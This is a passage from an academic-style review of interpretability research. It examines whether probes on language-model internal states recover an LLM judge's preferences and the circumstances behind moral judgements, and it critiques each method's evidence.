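None of this shows that a judge used the preference the probe decodes. Suppose a judge's state has one number for which answer is longer and a second for which answer follows the instructions better, and the later layers use only the number for length. A probe could decode the better answer from the second number. Copying the whole state from the run with the answers in the opposite order would reverse the verdict, because the copy includes the number for length. Both decoding and editing would succeed even though the judge never used its information about quality.

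The results on length bias are consistent with this possibility. If a judge had assessed quality correctly but length had outweighed that assessment, removing the length direction should have brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. Agreement with those labels stayed the same. This gives no sign of a hidden correct judgement, though it is not conclusive, because the edit may also have damaged other information.

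Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads would require erasing the probe's own direction, with the same checks as in the studies of concept erasure. The answer might differ between easy and adversarial pairs. On adversarial pairs, the probe scores 84.6% and the verdict 45.6%, so they disagree in at least 39% of cases and the verdict cannot simply follow what the probe reads.

### The judge's own view or a new judge?

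The probe's 84.6% accuracy shows that the judge's internal states distinguish better answers from worse ones, but not that the judge prefers the better ones. The probe learns from human labels which answers count as better. If someone reversed every label, the same training would produce a probe that agreed with the reversed labels 84.6% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram rightly avoid saying that the judge "knows" the right answer, though the title of their Microsoft study refers to recovering preference signals, which could suggest that the judge has a better opinion than it gives.

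Suppose the clinic model's hidden state stores each of the eight circumstances as a separate number. One doctor sees every patient with at least three of these circumstances, and another sees only patients who have a fever or are pregnant. A linear probe trained on either doctor's decisions could reproduce them perfectly from the same hidden states. It would be strange to call both sets of decisions the model's own view, and the model's actual verdict might match neither.

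The logit lens gives better evidence of a judge's own assessment than a probe trained on human labels, because it uses only the judge's output matrix. On the adversarial pairs, the lens gave the wrong verdict at every depth, and averaging its scores over all layers gave 46.1% agreement, almost the same as the final verdict's. These results show no sign that judges typically reach the right verdict in the middle layers and overturn it later. The lens could miss an intermediate verdict stored in a format the output matrix can't decode, but a probe trained on human labels can't settle whether there is one.

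A probe that captures the judge's general view of quality should also work on other kinds of questions, but this one did not. Its score dropped 29 points when it was moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2. A probe trained on one group of benchmarks and tested on another beat the verdict on only one of eight, although a method that pooled the datasets more carefully gained about 3 points. A probe would fail in this way if it had learned which surface features happen to go with the right answer on one test.

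Transfer between judges was slightly better. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on logit-lens scores from 49 judges and applied it to the remaining judge without using that judge's labels. This raised agreement on LLMBar by 7.7 points, but still not far above 50%. It slightly lowered agreement on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

The verdicts of four judge models agreed with human labels on LLMBar 43.7% of the time. A logit-lens probe trained on 256 human labels agreed 77.4% of the time, and judges fine-tuned on the same 256 labels agreed 88.1% of the time. Few people would say that fine-tuning uncovered the judge's original opinion. Both methods use labels to build a better judge from what the language model has already learned, but the probe has far fewer trainable parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

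On this evidence, the probe is better described as a new judge that takes the original judge's internal states as input. It can succeed only if those states contain something relevant to quality. Some other work better supports the idea of a hidden opinion. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite probes by Maiya and colleagues, some trained without human labels, that identified the preferred answer more accurately than the judges' own replies did. A stricter test would train a probe only on pairs of equal length where the judge's verdict and the human label agree, then apply it to pairs where they differ. If the probe matched the human labels on the disputed pairs, it could not have learned to do so from labels that contradicted the judge.

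## Can the circumstances behind a moral judgement be recovered?

Whether stealing medicine is wrong depends on who needs it, whether the thief could have paid and whether someone else now has to go without. A verdict leaves out nearly all of this. Eight relevant yes-or-no circumstances produce 256 different cases but only two verdicts, as in the clinic example. Moral judgement is also a hard test because cases with nearly identical wording can get opposite verdicts, and very different cases can get the same one.

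Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, measured how much context matters to people. They asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about what one should do. Of these, 23 named an action alone, such as helping, and 82 added context to an action. The researchers took the absolute difference between the shares of students who approved of an action with and without the context, and found that these differences were significantly above zero. But absolute differences can't be negative, so random variation in the answers would also have produced this result. The results for individual questions are better evidence, since about 85% of the students approved of helping but only 15% of helping a thief, and 5% approved of having a gun but 45% of having one to hunt animals.

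Recovering the circumstances behind a judgement can mean any of these:

1. A probe can read the circumstances stated in the text from a model's internal states.
2. The model's own judgement depended on those circumstances.
3. When a person made the judgement, a model can work out something about that person that the text doesn't mention, for instance that the judge once had a seriously ill child.

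### A single moral direction

Early work looked for one direction that separates right from wrong. Schramowski and colleagues turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions ("Should I lie?"), computed their embeddings with a version of BERT and applied principal component analysis. They called the first component, which explained about 26% of the variance, the moral direction m. A phrase with the embedding u then gets the score

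score = u · m

The scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. They also identified the more acceptable sentence in 84% of 966 sentence pairs from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios.

The result depended on the choice of verbs. The researchers had picked verbs rated in earlier work as clearly positive, clearly negative or in between. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component correlated at most moderately with people's answers. The table gives some of the scores, scaled from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

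| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | People online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The score changed sensibly in response to the thief. But adding "to defend myself" lowered the score for having a gun, whereas both groups of people judged it more favourably with that addition.

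Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, had already compared five ways of representing short moral stories. They trained classifiers on each representation to predict which moral concern a story involved, such as loyalty or fairness. The table shows accuracy averaged over four types of classifier.

| Representation | 500 everyday behaviours | 132 moral violations | 69 video descriptions |
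|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding from BERT | 48.2% | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Main verb only | 30.3% | 45.7% | 41.7% |
| Average of separate word vectors | 12.7% | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| Distance to words for each moral concern | 9.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Emotional tone of the words | 10.5% | 21.0% | 35.9% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the everyday behaviours, which had ten categories. The paper gives the same figure for the other two collections, but they had only five categories, so about 20% is a fairer baseline. The sentence embeddings did best on all three collections, though on the video descriptions they got only about two more stories right than the verb alone. Their errors often came from a single strong word. For example, a man who cheats his family out of their money counted as a case of disloyalty, but the classifier predicted fairness, presumably because of "cheats".

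*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, applied the one-direction approach to a newer embedding model, OpenAI's ada-002. The study used pairs of sentences from ETHICS in which one situation is more pleasant than the other, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. The first principal component identified the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a BERT model trained on the whole set of labelled pairs. The 73.7% figure was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, and it measures only pleasantness, which is one ingredient of a moral judgement. Accuracy stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 50 components, so even pleasantness took up more than one direction.

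### Why one score cannot identify the circumstance

Suppose a model represents a theft of medicine with two numbers. The first is 1 if a child will die without the medicine and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the thief leaves enough money to pay for it and 0 otherwise. If the moral direction gives both numbers the same weight, the score is

score = −2 + a + b

A theft by a desperate parent who leaves no money has the vector (1, 0), and a theft by someone with a mild headache who pays has (0, 1). Both thefts score −1. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether need or payment made the theft less bad, but a probe on the full vector can read need and payment separately.

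With different weights, one number could in principle identify the case, as in the clinic model whose circumstances added 1, 2, 4 and so on. This requires a complete list of the relevant circumstances and their weights, and a score that nothing else affects. A moral score for ordinary text meets none of these conditions. An embedding from BERT's larger version has 1,024 numbers, so embeddings with the same score can still differ in 1,023 other directions.

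### Do stated circumstances change a model's verdict?

The most direct way to test whether a judgement depends on a circumstance is to change the circumstance and ask again. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, March 2026) does this with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". Its opening example is a law-abiding person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might for their own child.

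A language model wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Sauter and Schirmer put each version to 22 models 60 times, with different wordings and orders of the two options, and calculated

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

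Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). On average, the models shifted most in response to consequences.

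So the models' verdicts respond to these changes, but it is less clear how much of the response is due to the moral content of the added words. The study had no control with morally irrelevant additions, and any extra detail on one side of a dilemma might shift the answer somewhat.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also subtracted the hidden state for each original dilemma from the hidden state for its variation and averaged the differences. On new dilemmas, adding a multiple of this average increased the shift, and subtracting it could remove or reverse the shift. However, they gave more weight in the average to dilemmas where the variation had made the model more willing to break the rule. The direction may therefore partly represent the verdict, in which case subtracting it would make the model stricter regardless of the circumstances.

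*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) reports a narrower test of one circumstance, whether a side effect is harmful or helpful. People are more likely to call a harmful side effect intentional than a helpful one, even when the person who caused it knew about it and did not care either way. Fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma had the same bias in their ratings, while the original models had little of it. Copying the original model's hidden state into one critical layer of the fine-tuned model eliminated the bias. Because that copy overwrites everything fine-tuning had changed up to that layer, the experiment locates the bias but does not isolate a representation of the side effect.

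### Which moral concern is at stake?

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, holds that moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a linear probe for each of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones on similar topics. At their best layers, all six probes classified a small set of new sentences without error.

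The study focused on the angles between the probes' directions. If the model only detected that a sentence was about morality, the six directions would be nearly identical, but their average cosine similarity was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral concerns therefore have largely separate directions that share something, which could be emotional charge, since the study did not rule that out.

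Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas between two concerns. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller to spare him hours of pain, which sets care against authority. If the model represented this as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane through the directions for care and authority. Only about 12% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for the planes of unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson takes the remaining 88% to represent the conflict itself. But each dilemma probe had over 2,000 weights and only 16 training pairs, so much of that 88% could be noise or details of the particular stories.

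These probes can decode the general type of moral concern, but the models gave no verdicts, so the study could not test whether verdicts depend on this information. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They found directions for five of the concerns in 14 models, and adding a direction to the hidden state shifted the models' moral answers as expected. However, an added direction can change an answer that would not otherwise have depended on it, so adding one gives weaker evidence that a model uses the information than erasing or swapping what is already there.

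### Five circumstances behind blame

An October study, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, comes closest to testing whether the circumstances behind a verdict can be recovered. It covers five circumstances that psychologists consider central to blame:

- intention, whether the person acted deliberately
- voluntariness, whether the person acted freely and not under pressure
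- foreknowledge, whether the person foresaw the outcome or should have
- controllability, whether the person could have prevented it
- obligation, whether the person had a duty to prevent it.

In one scenario, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses their building, and the soldier who carries out the order knows too. The model must rate each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The benchmark has 7,639 such questions in English and Chinese, some based on classic psychological scenarios and some on real stories from Reddit.

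The researchers trained linear probes on five open models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, using the hidden state from which the model produces its rating. For the classic scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of scenario excluded from its training data. Accuracy for intention and obligation approached 90% in the three larger models, compared with 50% for chance. The probes were less accurate for foreknowledge, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. In most layers of the larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier based on the scenario's words.

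This is good evidence that stated circumstances can be decoded, but the models reasoned in writing before giving their ratings. If a model had just written that the general did not know about the workers, a probe could pick up that sentence. A classifier given only the scenario does not control for this.

The other complication is that a probe may predict intention from the model's verdict alone. If 80% of people who acted intentionally get high blame and 80% of those who acted unintentionally get low blame, a probe that could read only the verdict would predict intention with 80% accuracy. Comparing intentional and unintentional cases with the same verdict would solve this problem, because that probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

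To test whether the encoded circumstances influence the verdict, Yu and colleagues took each probe's direction, removed what it shared with the other four, and added the rest to the model's activations, or subtracted it, just before the model gave its rating. A test passed if the rating moved as predicted in significantly more than half of the cases when compared with each of three controls: no edit, a random direction, and the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Across all five circumstances, 33 of 50 tests passed at 60% depth, but only 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the last layer. Controllability passed least often.

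The passes show that the later layers respond to these directions in particular. But the researchers expected all five circumstances to increase blame, so a direction that partly meant "high blame" would also pass. Removing the overlap with the other probes reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out. A stricter test would use cases where the same circumstance should have different effects. For example, the general's knowledge of the workers should greatly increase his blame, but the same knowledge should matter much less for someone who could not have stopped the strike. If an edit to foreknowledge reproduced this difference, it could not simply be increasing blame regardless of the case.

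### Components that serve every kind of judgement

Some part of the network must carry the circumstances to the verdict. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for that part among the attention heads of 14 models, which carry information between positions in the text. Given "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may prefer "justified" or "wrong" as the next word. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the preference changed. In each model, they selected the ten heads with the clearest effect on moral pairs.

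To test whether these heads are specific to morality, they made new pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 passed. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads mattered just as much for some phrases that involve no judgement of conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. They therefore seem to support good-or-bad judgements in general.

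The models also depend partly on these ten heads. Liga and colleagues took 400 scenarios from ETHICS, half of them acceptable and half not, and replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. This removed 37 to 39% of the difference in score between the two groups, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Most of the difference remained, so other components must also contribute. When the models had to choose between two options instead of completing a sentence, replacing the ten heads had a clearly larger effect than replacing random ones in only about half of the models.

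The heads' output also encodes which of the five standards applies (morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence), but this information has only a small influence on the verdict. A linear classifier could identify the standard from the output with 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the information is spread widely through the network. Removing the direction associated with moral words from the eight smaller models weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and in seven of the eight it affected the other verdicts less.

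One experiment varied only who bears the harm, using 23 sets of phrases such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the version that endangers someone else 90% of the time. The models often judged that version more harshly too, with a clear difference in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt and none in the opposite direction. But deleting the neurons that had seemed specific to morality weakened the verdicts on both versions about equally. Who bears the harm can therefore be decoded and sometimes affects the answer, but the components that connect this information to the answer remain unknown.

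### Circumstances that the text does not state

All of these experiments concern circumstances in the text. Suppose instead that someone reads the account of the stolen medicine and calls the theft justified because her own child was once seriously ill, and that a model is given only the account and her verdict. If the model's training data included no information about her, then by the data processing inequality its internal state can contain no more information about her child's illness than the account and verdict do.

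If the model is given only the account, which is the same for every judge, its state contains no information about an individual judge's circumstances. If it is also given the verdict, it can use any correlation between verdicts and circumstances. Suppose half of all judges are parents, and 80% of parents but only 40% of other people call the theft justified. A verdict of "justified" then raises the probability that the judge is a parent from 50% to 67%. On average, the verdict supplies about 0.12 of the one bit needed to determine whether a judge is a parent. The state would be the same for a parent and a non-parent who gave the same verdict, so a third of the people classified as parents would be non-parents.

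The strength of such correlations varies. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people's demographic and psychological traits, and combinations of them, predicted how harmful they rated the same prompts. Among the 137 people who labelled moral norms for *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), women and city dwellers tended to give higher ratings for agreement with a moral judgement. But *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between annotators' demographic traits and the moral concerns they scored high on.

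A longer text can reveal much more about its author than a verdict can. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a probe estimated authors' ages from the running memory of a language model that had processed their comments. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age, and it beat that guess for 216 of 300 authors. The probe learned only which ways of writing go with which ages. The authors were invented, and a language model wrote their comments, which may follow stereotypes more closely than real people's writing does.

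None of these studies tested whether a model can recover the private circumstances behind a person's moral judgement. Correctly guessing that a judge is a parent would not show that being a parent affected the verdict, and a model that writes explanations could produce a plausible reason either way. Researchers could assign the circumstance at random, for example by privately telling half of the judges that the thief had stolen before. A model would then read only the shared account and each judge's verdict and explanation, with any direct mention of that information removed. If a probe on the model's internal states could tell the two groups of judges apart, researchers could then compare it with a classifier that reads the same words.
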